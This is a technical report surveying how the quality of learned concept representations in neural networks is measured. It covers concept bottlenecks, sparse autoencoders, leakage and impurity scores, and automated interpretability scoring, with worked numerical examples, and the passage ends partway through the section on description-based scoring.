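# Measuring the quality of learned concept representations

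## What a concept representation is and why its quality is hard to measure

A concept representation is a set of features inside a machine-learning model that stand, or should stand, for concepts such as "white seabird" or "legal text", together with the values those features take on each input. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer to produce an answer. People can't read these numbers directly, so interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks learn and how they reach their outputs, build concept representations to explain a network in terms people understand.

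Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use an example to show why explanations in terms of concepts are useful. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a red sports car "positive". An older kind of explanation highlights the pixels that contributed most to the label, which in this case cover the car. The highlighting doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the car, to its being red or to its being sporty, so we can't use it to predict how the classifier will label a red bus. An explanation in terms of concepts could show which it was, provided that the features named after those concepts actually represent them, which is what measures of quality are meant to test.

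### Concepts and features

In this report, a concept is a property of the input that classes or texts can share, such as a colour, a body part or a topic. The literature has several other definitions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of useful knowledge. For example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad review of the field, describes a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a name in any human language.

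A feature is a part of the model, either one unit (a "neuron") or one direction in the space of activations, whose activation researchers read as evidence for something in the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three stricter definitions without firmly committing to any. A feature could be any function of the input, any property of the input that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activation both predict the concept and influence the model's behaviour. The first, looser definition suits a discussion of measures better, because researchers are often trying to find out whether a feature influences anything.

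In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained a QPM, a type of image classifier, on a mixture of bird and car photographs. A QPM describes each class by about five features and adds up their activations to get the class's score. Some of the features it uses for the Western Gull, a seabird, also fire on cars. Such features are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic feature responds to one. Colour is the only plausible thing the gulls and cars have in common, but it is unlikely to explain the overlap because most of the car classes contain cars of many colours.

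The trouble with such a feature shows up in the scores. Say that it responds to white plumage on gulls and to headlamps on cars, and that its activation on a photograph of a gull is 4. The classifier adds 4 to the score of every class that has the feature. The gull classes ought to gain, but the car classes gain 4 as well, with no headlamp in sight. This is interference: false activation on outputs that do not share the concept present in the input. In symbols, the error in the list of class scores is

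$$\Delta z = f_d \cdot (\mathbb{1}^{Y_d} - \mathbb{1}^{Y_c})$$

where $f_d$ is the activation of feature $d$, $Y_d$ is the set of classes that have the feature, $Y_c$ is the subset of those classes that share the concept in the picture, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is a list with a one for every class in the set and a zero for every other class.

A common explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. In one toy network studied by Elhage and colleagues, five features share a two-dimensional space by pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives that feature's apparent strength, so when a single feature is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours appears to be active at cos 72°, or about 0.31. Elhage and colleagues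 also call this interference, though it arises between features rather than in the class scores, as it did for the gull. A network can tolerate the overlap when features are rarely active together, since a nonlinear step can filter out small values.

Barez and colleagues caution against treating polysemanticity as proof of superposition, because superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. The gull classifier is an example. It uses a yes-or-no table to assign features to classes, which Norrenbrock and colleagues argue rules out superposition among those final features, yet some of them still respond to both gulls and cars.

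"Polysemantic" may also not describe a fact about the network. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, a neuron that fires on tigers and cars represents one concept, "tiger or car", and looks polysemantic only because people have no word for it. Norrenbrock and colleagues want a distinction that doesn't depend on vocabulary, so they check whether the activations that lead up to the feature fall into separate groups. If gulls and cars fall into different groups, they count as two concepts. If all the inputs form one group, the feature may be monosemantic for the network even though nobody can say what it detects.

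### Where concept representations come from

The original concept bottleneck model, introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), splits a predictor into two functions. The first, *g*, maps an input *x* to a score for each concept on a list that people have written in advance. The second, *f*, makes the prediction from those scores alone, giving *f*(*g*(*x*)). A medical model might score "bone spurs" and similar concepts, then predict the severity of arthritis. Training requires examples with concept labels, which are expensive. Later versions take the labels from language models or from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) warns that such labels can be wrong about individual images. Careful labelling would not remove every problem. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as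 Intended?*, examined trained bottleneck models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. A concept's score can also carry information about the target label or other concepts, which is called leakage.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept labels. It is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger one as a sparse sum of many learned features. An encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a longer list *z* of feature activations, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

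$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope that concepts which share a neuron will end up on separate features, such as gulls on one and cars on another. But the formula has no term for concepts, so researchers, or the language models they use, name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. The formula also doesn't determine a single set of features. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different sets of features reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in sparsity or initialisation can produce very different sets.

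To test what a model's activations encode, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier (typically a logistic regression) that predicts some property from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the property is decodable. Researchers have to choose the property in advance, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, so a probe will not find a concept that nobody thought of. Decodability also does not show that the model's task requires the property, since *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties the task does not require. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that accuracy cannot be used to determine which direction, if any, the model uses.

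### Why every measure is a proxy

Measuring a concept representation would be easy if we could compare it with a list of the concepts a network actually uses, but no such list exists for any large network. Chanin (2026) concludes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the field therefore has to rely on proxies to evaluate SAEs. Judging features by eye does not solve the problem, because researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", so named because its activation correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text. That correlation does not establish that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, although the name makes this easy to assume.

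A proxy for what, though? The measures in use track at least three things, and the gull-and-car feature fares differently on each.

Some measures track how well a feature matches human concepts by comparing the inputs on which it fires with the inputs that people have labeled as showing a concept. Our feature does badly against the label "gull" because it fires on cars. The result also depends on whose concepts supply the labels. Marconato and colleagues observe that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

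Other measures test how easily a feature can be described. A person or a language model studies examples, writes a description of the feature and uses it to predict where the feature will fire next. The same feature could score rather well here, because "gulls and cars" is a short description and may predict the activations accurately. A good description can even hide a distinction. Norrenbrock and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on black things and on brown things. A measure based on language would accept "dark" as a summary, although the network may treat the two colours as entirely different.

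A third group measures downstream utility, or how much a representation helps with a task outside its own training objective. The task might be classification, steering (amplifying a feature to change what a language model writes), or conformal prediction (producing a set of candidate labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate). Even if the gull-and-car feature is easy to describe, it can hurt performance on tasks like these when it activates falsely and raises the scores of the wrong classes.

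### How the three come apart

A feature can be useful even if people have no name for it. Schut and colleagues searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted directions from its activations, kept those that carried information absent from human games, and checked that another AI system could learn from them. Four top grandmasters then studied positions illustrating the concepts, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn a useful concept that has no name yet. They may be unable to learn other unnamed features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the label very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

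Conversely, a feature can have an obvious name even though the model makes little or no use of it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count simple shapes. In its final layers, a probe could predict the total count from the activations at a single shape's position with over 90% accuracy, so "number of objects" would be a fair label. But when Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from an image containing a different number of shapes, the model's answer did not change. In the middle layers, the probe predicted the count poorly, yet the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

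That result came from a small model on artificial images. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report a less clear-cut version in a language model with nine billion parameters. They broke a truthfulness probe down into SAE features. Removing features that were important to both the probe and the model's true-or-false answer flipped that answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe flipped it in about 6%, and removing random features flipped it in 1%. On held-out data, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 9%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answer, but a researcher who assumed that the features most important to the probe were also the most important to the model would often have been wrong.

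A feature can score well on one measure of quality and badly on another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) tested whether the words that activate a feature match the words it promotes in the output, and whether amplifying the feature really promotes those words. A feature for "primary" scored 0.82 on the first test and almost zero on the second. When they amplified it strongly, the model just repeated "school". A feature for "hair" scored zero on the first test and 0.81 on the second, and at the right strength it produced fluent sentences about hair. Features rarely scored high on both tests.

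A high description score is only weak evidence that an SAE will be useful for steering a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked 90 SAEs from three language models by ease of description and by usefulness for steering. They compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, and got about 0.30. Ties aside, that means the two rankings agree on roughly 65 of every 100 pairs of SAEs, where chance would give 50. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features best suited to steering, the association vanished.

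### What a good measure should do

Chanin lists properties that a good proxy for SAE quality should have, and most of them also apply to other concept representations. The same representation should get nearly the same score under a new random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as which examples to sample. The scores of better and worse representations should also differ by clearly more than the variation between seeds. If a new seed alone can move a score by 0.02, a lead of 0.01 doesn't show that one representation is better. Chanin audited a standard benchmark and found commonly used measures that fail these modest requirements.

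Repeatability and separation are not enough, because an arbitrary function of the features could have both. A measure should also not improve because of irrelevant changes. In the SAE training formula, for example, dividing every feature activation by ten and multiplying the decoder's directions by ten cuts the sparsity penalty by nine tenths, yet the reconstruction stays exactly the same and every feature fires on the same inputs as before. Barez and colleagues explain that SAE designers typically fix the length of the decoder's directions to prevent this. Scores for ease of description have a similar weakness, because random sets of features can score about as well as trained ones, as Rocchi and colleagues note.

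Finally, a measure should track ground truth where it exists. Researchers can build artificial activations from directions they chose, train SAEs on them and check that the score rises as the SAEs recover more of those directions. They can also mix bird and car classes in one dataset, so that they know which classes should not share a concept. For a real network on ordinary data, the nearest thing to ground truth is a set of human-labelled concepts, which is only a partial substitute. Rocchi and colleagues therefore test whether a few of an SAE's features can together recover the concepts one would expect to find, without requiring each labelled concept to match a single feature. An SAE may contain much else, but if none of its features line up with anything recognisable, there is reason to question the whole decomposition.

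## Comparing learned concepts with labelled ones

The most direct way to test a concept representation is to compare it with human labels. Suppose annotators have marked which photographs show a bird with white wings. A researcher can count how often the "white wings" feature matches their labels. The share of photographs where the two match is the concept accuracy, which Marconato and colleagues describe as the most common quantitative check on learned concepts.

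Accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 3% of the birds in a dataset have a hooked beak, a feature that never fires is 97% accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5.

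Both numbers depend on how accurate the labels are. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The most popular was CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs that 72 of the papers use. Its concept labels contain annotator errors and gaps (for instance where a body part isn't visible), and some of its concepts are subjective, so a feature that doesn't match a CUB label may still be right.

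### What an accurate concept can hide

Even with perfect labels, concept accuracy can miss extra information that a concept's representation carries about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, show this with two artificial representations of the same five yes-or-no concepts. In the "pure" one, a concept that is present gets a random number between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one gets a random number between 0 and 0.05. In the "impure" one, they divided each of those ranges into 16 slots and used the slot to record which of the other four concepts were present. Both representations are 100% accurate when the numbers are rounded to 0 or 1, but any single number in the impure one is enough to work out all five concepts.

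Leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, occurs in trained networks without anyone designing it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The right answer to both was always no, so a classifier given the true concept labels could only guess whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, given only the concept scores, was right 69% of the time. The concept network had been trained first, without the odd-or-even labels, so those labels can't have shaped its scores. The researchers' explanation is that a score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, and this distance carries a good deal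 of information about the digit's shape.

Another of their experiments tested whether concepts leak into one another. They drew three independent random coordinates and defined one concept for each, which was whether the coordinate was positive. The class label was "yes" if at least two were positive. They then trained a bottleneck with one dimension per concept and measured how well each dimension predicted the concepts it was not meant to represent. Since the concepts were independent, the AUC should have been about 0.5. It was between 0.63 and 0.67, although every dimension predicted its own concept almost perfectly.

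When Mahinpei and colleagues left the third concept out of the bottleneck, the other two dimensions predicted it with AUCs of about 0.75. The class label itself would predict any one of the concepts with an AUC of exactly 0.75. The two remaining dimensions had come to encode the missing information during training, and the bottleneck predicted the class almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999 compared with the 0.875 possible from the true labels of the two concepts.

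Leakage matters most when someone tries to correct a model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's information about the spread.

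Parisini and colleagues also trained pairs of bottleneck models that standard scores did not distinguish. In one pair, both models had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy on images of simple 3D shapes. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should be harmless. One model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower than that classifier.

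### The purity matrix and the two impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned Mahinpei and colleagues' informal test into a measure. Suppose that there are *k* concepts, with true labels $c_1,\dots,c_k$ and learned representations $\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_k$. For every pair, they train a small network $\psi_{ij}$ to predict true concept *j* from the learned representation of concept *i*, and enter its AUC on test data in a table called the purity matrix:

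$$\pi(\hat c, c)_{ij} = \mathrm{AUC}\big(\psi_{ij}(\hat c_i),\, c_j\big)$$

Entries on the diagonal show how well each representation predicts its own concept. The others show how well it predicts the rest.

Take 100 birds and two concepts, white plumage and webbed feet. Fifty birds are white, of which 40 have webbed feet. Of the 50 that are not white, 10 have webbed feet. Someone who knew only whether each bird was white could predict webbed feet with an AUC of 0.80, and the same holds in reverse. Below, the left-hand matrix comes from the true labels and the right-hand one from an imaginary trained model:

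$$\pi(c,c)=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.80\\ 0.80 & 1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \pi(\hat c,c)=\begin{pmatrix}0.98 & 0.90\\ 0.84 & 0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

The model's "white plumage" representation predicts webbed feet with an AUC of 0.90, when whiteness alone would give 0.80. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) adds up such discrepancies:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\|\pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\big\|_F$$

The double bars mean that we square every entry of the difference, add the squares and take the square root. Here the differences are −0.02, 0.10, 0.04 and −0.04. Their squares sum to 0.0136, whose square root is 0.117. With two concepts the factor 2/*k* is 1, so the OIS is also 0.117. The factor keeps the score between 0 and 1, because two AUCs can differ by at most one half.

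Requiring different concepts to be uncorrelated would be simpler than comparing with the matrix of true labels, but it would penalise accurate models when the concepts are correlated in the data. In this example, white birds tend to have webbed feet. If we put 0.5 in place of each 0.80, a flawless model that output the true labels would score 0.42, far worse than the leaky model's 0.117. Any representation that identifies white birds perfectly also lets a classifier predict webbed feet with an AUC of 0.80, so a model could reach 0.5 only by getting worse at recognising white birds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that many of the concept labels in CUB, a real dataset, are also highly correlated.

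Leakage can occur even when concept representations are uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, a training method that forces the representations of different concepts to be uncorrelated, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the dimensions they examined. Correlation measures only linear relationships, and a neural network can also use nonlinear ones.

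The OIS looks at one representation at a time, so it can miss information that several share. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) is meant to catch this. For each true concept *j* and a threshold *β* between 0 and 1, it sets aside the "niche", meaning the representations whose absolute correlation with concept *j* is above *β*. A classifier then tries to predict the concept from all the others. Writing $\mathrm{NI}_j(\beta)$ for the AUC of that classifier, the score is the average over concepts and thresholds:

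$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{NI}_j(\beta)\,d\beta$$

A value near 0.5 means that representations outside the niche carry no information about the concept. But unlike the OIS, the NIS has no term for what the true labels would give. In the example of the 100 birds, the true labels of the two concepts have a correlation of 0.6. If these labels are the representation, both are in the niche for thresholds below 0.6, which leaves nothing to predict from, so the AUC is 0.5. Above 0.6, the other concept's label is outside the niche and gives an AUC of 0.80. The NIS is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.62, even though the representation has no leakage.

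Both scores were higher for the impure artificial representation described earlier than for the pure one, as they should be. The OIS was 22.6% compared with 4.7%, and the NIS was 72% compared with 66%. Three of four older measures from research on disentanglement, which aims for representations whose parts vary independently, showed no significant difference between the two representations, and the fourth differed by less than half a percentage point.

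Parisini and colleagues later found problems with both scores. They computed them for "hard" bottlenecks, which pass only yes-or-no values to the classifier and whose concept predictor is trained without the class labels. By their definition such a model can't leak, but its OIS was well above zero, and in some cases comparable to that of models with serious leakage. The OIS also varied widely when they recomputed it for the same model, because each evaluation trains a new set of small networks. The NIS was very high for hard bottlenecks and appeared to fall as leakage rose.

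Researchers still use both scores. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalised the information that concepts carry about the input during training, and they cite lower OIS and NIS as evidence that this reduces leakage. On CUB, the OIS of a bottleneck that predicts a probability distribution for each concept fell from 4.3% to 2.4%. But a hard bottleneck with a separately trained concept predictor, a design that Parisini and colleagues consider free of leakage, scored worse in the same comparison, at 3.8%. A drop of one or two points in OIS is therefore weak evidence by itself. The OIS also squares its differences, so it counts missing information as heavily as surplus information, and a model can improve its score just by learning its concepts more accurately.

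### Measuring leakage about the class label

The two impurity scores compare concepts with other concepts, and neither looks directly at the class label. Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task leakage score does:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the label *y*. The score is the share of that uncertainty that the learned concept removes but the true concept doesn't. If the learned concept is less informative than the true one, the score is zero, so poor learning doesn't count as leakage. A companion score, interconcept leakage, treats pairs of concepts the same way.

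To check these scores, Parisini and colleagues tested how well each one tracks the damage that appears when true concepts replace predicted ones. Concepts-task leakage correlated with the damage more strongly than the OIS did in all eight settings. The correlations were 0.72 for leakage and 0.44 for the OIS on CUB, and 0.49 and −0.06 on images of skin lesions. Interconcept leakage did so in only five of the eight settings. Mutual information is hard to estimate, however. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a related measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and report that its stability depends on the type of classifier used for the estimate.

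Debole and colleagues compare how well the true and learned concepts predict the class, without using mutual information. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class label, weakest first. Then they train two linear classifiers, one on the true concept labels and one on the learned concepts, to predict the class from the first concept alone, from the first two, and so on up to all *k*. The most weakly related concepts should be nearly useless for predicting the class, so if the learned versions do much better than the true ones, they must contain extra information.

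They measure performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of real positives that the classifier finds). If $\mathrm{gap}_\ell$ is the F1 from the first *ℓ* learned concepts minus the F1 from the first *ℓ* true ones, then

$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell,0),\qquad Z=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

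Suppose there are three concepts. The true labels give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the learned ones give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85, so the gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05. The negative gap counts as zero, which makes the average gap 0.117. *Z*, the average room for improvement over the true labels, is one third. Dividing the average gap by *Z* gives a LEAK of 0.35.

Debole and colleagues used this score to study bottlenecks whose concept labels come from foundation models, large general-purpose models that can match images with text or answer questions about them. The best labeller for CUB reached 97% precision and 90% recall against the expert labels, but on artificial images of 3D shapes no labeller had a precision much above 30%.

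On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict the person's recorded gender from 39 other concepts, such as hair colour and glasses. The four bottlenecks with machine-made labels did this as well as or better than the one with expert labels, with F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.95. Their concepts agreed much less with the expert labels, scoring 0.32 to 0.51 against 0.75 for the expert-labelled model, so choosing a model by task performance alone would have favoured worse concepts. Some of the paper's concept scores are as low as 0.17, so they are safer to read as a ranking than to compare with the guessing level of 0.5. LEAK was 0.41 for the expert-labelled model and between 0.42 and 0.99 for the others.

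On CUB, however, the machine-labelled bottlenecks had almost no leakage, at 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the expert-labelled one. Lower leakage doesn't mean their concepts were better, since one of them had a LEAK of 0.01 but very inaccurate concepts and an F1 of only 0.27 on the task. A representation that contains little information has little to leak, so a low leakage score is informative only alongside a measure of accuracy.

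Rounding a model's concept scores can also expose leakage, without any concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of fictional robots of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. They rounded each model's concept scores to yes or no and fed them back into the model. This keeps the model's answers about which concepts are present and removes only the extra information in the exact scores. Rounding lowered the accuracy of bottlenecks trained on automatically chosen or labelled concepts about as much as substituting the true concept values did, so these models had been relying on the exact scores. For a standard bottleneck, the drop was roughly 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on the concept set.

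### When a concept is a vector

Some newer models give each concept a whole list of numbers, called an embedding, which leaves nothing obvious to compare with a yes-or-no label. The Concept Alignment Score (CAS), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, deals with this by clustering. For each concept, an algorithm groups the test images by the similarity of their embeddings. If the embedding represents "white wings", most groups should consist almost entirely of white-winged birds or almost entirely of other birds. The score for concept *i* is

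$$h_i = 1-\frac{H(C_i\mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)}$$

where $H(C_i)$ is the uncertainty about the concept's label and $H(C_i\mid\Pi_i)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know an image's group. Suppose that four of eight birds have white wings and the algorithm makes two groups of four. If it separates the birds perfectly, the score is 1. If each group contains one bird that belongs in the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.81 bits out of 1 and the score drops to 0.19. The CAS averages this over all concepts and over many different numbers of groups. The upper end of that range adds little, because once every image has its own group, any representation scores 1.

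By this measure, concept embedding models matched or beat ordinary bottlenecks, and they were usually better at the task too. But the CAS generalises concept accuracy and, like it, doesn't fall when a concept's embedding also carries the class label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues noticed that within the white-winged group, the embeddings formed smaller clusters by species, and they took this as a sign that the model had learned a meaningful hierarchy. We would also expect these clusters if the "white wings" embedding carried the class label. Parisini and colleagues later found that these models leak information about both the label and other concepts, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the models' richer representations tend to amplify this leakage.

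Parisini and colleagues show that an embedding model with more leakage can respond better to corrections, so correcting concepts is no substitute for measuring leakage. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiments, an embedding model lost at most about 0.2 percentage points after corrections to automated concepts, mainly because the procedure changed the concepts of only about 5% of the robots. Galliamov and colleagues did not rely on the CAS, which they consider specific to embedding models, and looked instead at how steadily accuracy rises as a user corrects more concepts.

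### Judging unlabelled features against a bottleneck

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no labels, so none of these scores applies to them directly. In December 2025, Rocchi and colleagues proposed using a trained concept bottleneck as a reference. Both models have a dictionary, a list of directions in the same activation space, with one direction per concept in the bottleneck and one per feature in the SAE. For each concept direction $v_i$, they look for a small set of SAE directions that add up to it:

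$$\alpha_i^*=\arg\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \|v_i-\alpha^\top D\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

*D* is the SAE's dictionary and *α* holds the weight on each of its directions. The weights can't be negative, because SAE features only add to an activation. The *λ* term favours solutions that use few features. Coverage is the share of the concept directions' squared length that these weighted sums of dictionary directions reproduce.

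Rocchi and colleagues add several other measures. Alignment is the average of two correlations, one between each SAE direction and its nearest concept direction, and one between their activations across images. *R*² measures how well a linear formula predicts all the bottleneck's concept scores from the SAE's activations. To compute an F1 score, they match each SAE feature to the concept it correlates with best, then check for every image whether the 20 most active features correspond to the 20 most active concepts.

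They argue that none of these is enough alone. An SAE can cover a concept without having any single feature that points along it. A feature can point in the right direction and still fire on different images, since the two models use different thresholds. And *R*² can be high when the information about each concept is scattered over hundreds of features. Their clearest evidence is a comparison between a trained SAE and one with random, untrained directions. These are the results for an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs:

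| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| *R*² | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| F1 of most active concepts | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Alignment | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The random SAE scored much higher than the trained one on coverage, because its directions are so widely spread that sums of them can reach almost any target. The trained SAE scored higher on the other measures in all six combinations of network and dataset, though sometimes only slightly. For one network on CUB, alignment was 0.0922 for the trained SAE and 0.0919 for the random one. F1 never rose above 0.18 in this test, so even the trained SAEs' most active features rarely matched the bottleneck's most active concepts.

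Which SAE looks best also depends on the measure, so a researcher who reports only one in effect chooses the result. On CUB with ResNet-50, one design had the highest coverage and another the highest F1. Allowing more features to be active at once improved coverage, *R*² and F1 but made the directions match less well.

The reference is itself imperfect, because most of the experiments use a bottleneck that learned its concepts and its task together, and joint training encourages leakage. The bottleneck's direction for "white wings" may be partly a direction for certain species. An SAE would then get credit for reproducing the mixture. Rocchi and colleagues found similar results with other kinds of bottleneck, but they didn't select those bottlenecks for low leakage.

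### Whether human concepts should be the standard

All these measures except the rounding test use human concepts as the standard. The main objection is that a network may use concepts that people have never named, such as the chess concepts Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero. An unnamed concept has no column in the purity matrix, so representing it well does not raise the model's score.

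Learning a useful concept that the annotators left out can count against a model. When Mahinpei and colleagues left one of three concepts out of their bottleneck, information about it turned up in the other two dimensions, where it looked like impurity. They knew what the extra information was because they had removed the concept themselves. In an ordinary network, a leakage score can't distinguish a useful unlabelled concept from an accidental cue such as background colour.

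Annotators leave things out even when the concepts are easy to name. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' tests, the concept list included only the six kinds of robot foot that appeared in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots had one of four other kinds. Every listed concept was set to its true value, so concept accuracy was perfect. The model classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, for which it lacked a concept it needed.

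Marconato and colleagues define an interpretable representation as one that lets a machine and a particular person communicate. A feature that matches nothing in that person's vocabulary isn't interpretable to them, however useful it is to the network, so it should get a low score. Rocchi and colleagues are more moderate. They accept that human concepts are incomplete and biased, so they don't penalise an SAE for having features outside the list of labelled concepts.

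I find the reply convincing as far as it goes.

The right test of whether an explanation can safely call a feature "white wings" is whether the feature agrees with how people use those words. For a study of what the network computes, however, a low score may only mean that the list of concepts was too short.

The reply is also an objection to the usual way of running these tests. Labels in a public dataset record how its annotators used a word, and Marconato and colleagues point out that a particular expert may use the same word differently. A high score on CUB therefore doesn't guarantee that an ornithologist would understand the model's concepts as intended. People can also learn new concepts, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's did, so a feature that matches none of today's labels may still be learnable.

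## Scoring how well a feature can be described

Scoring features by how easily they can be described requires no list of labelled concepts. The descriptions are free text, so a feature can score well for a concept that no annotator thought to list. A large SAE can have a million features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have language models write the descriptions and predict from them when each feature activates. They call this automated interpretability scoring.

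### From examples to a score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use a typical version of this test in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs. They run two million tokens (words or pieces of words) through a language model and record where each feature fires. For each of 1,000 features, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and a sample of others, mark the tokens on which it fires, and ask a language model to describe what the marked passages have in common. A second language model, the judge, then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Four activate the feature, and the other ten are chosen at random from the corpus. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

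Suppose the description is "legal text about contracts", none of the ten random passages happens to activate the feature, and the judge makes these predictions:

| | Prediction: fires | Prediction: doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires (4 passages) | 3 | 1 |
| Feature doesn't fire (10 passages) | 1 | 9 |

Twelve of the 14 predictions are right, so the score is 0.86. Even a judge that always predicts "doesn't fire" would score 0.71, because ten of the 14 passages are non-activating. Other researchers use equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. On such a test, a judge with the same success rates (75% on activating passages and 90% on the rest) would score 0.825, and one that always predicts "doesn't fire" would score 0.50. Scores from the two tests are not comparable.

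In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used this kind of test, called detection, and a finer one called fuzzing. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the description. If the description is about the "tight end" position in American football, the judge should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked. Simulation, an older method that takes more compute, has a model predict how strongly the feature fires on every token, then correlates the predictions with the real activations.

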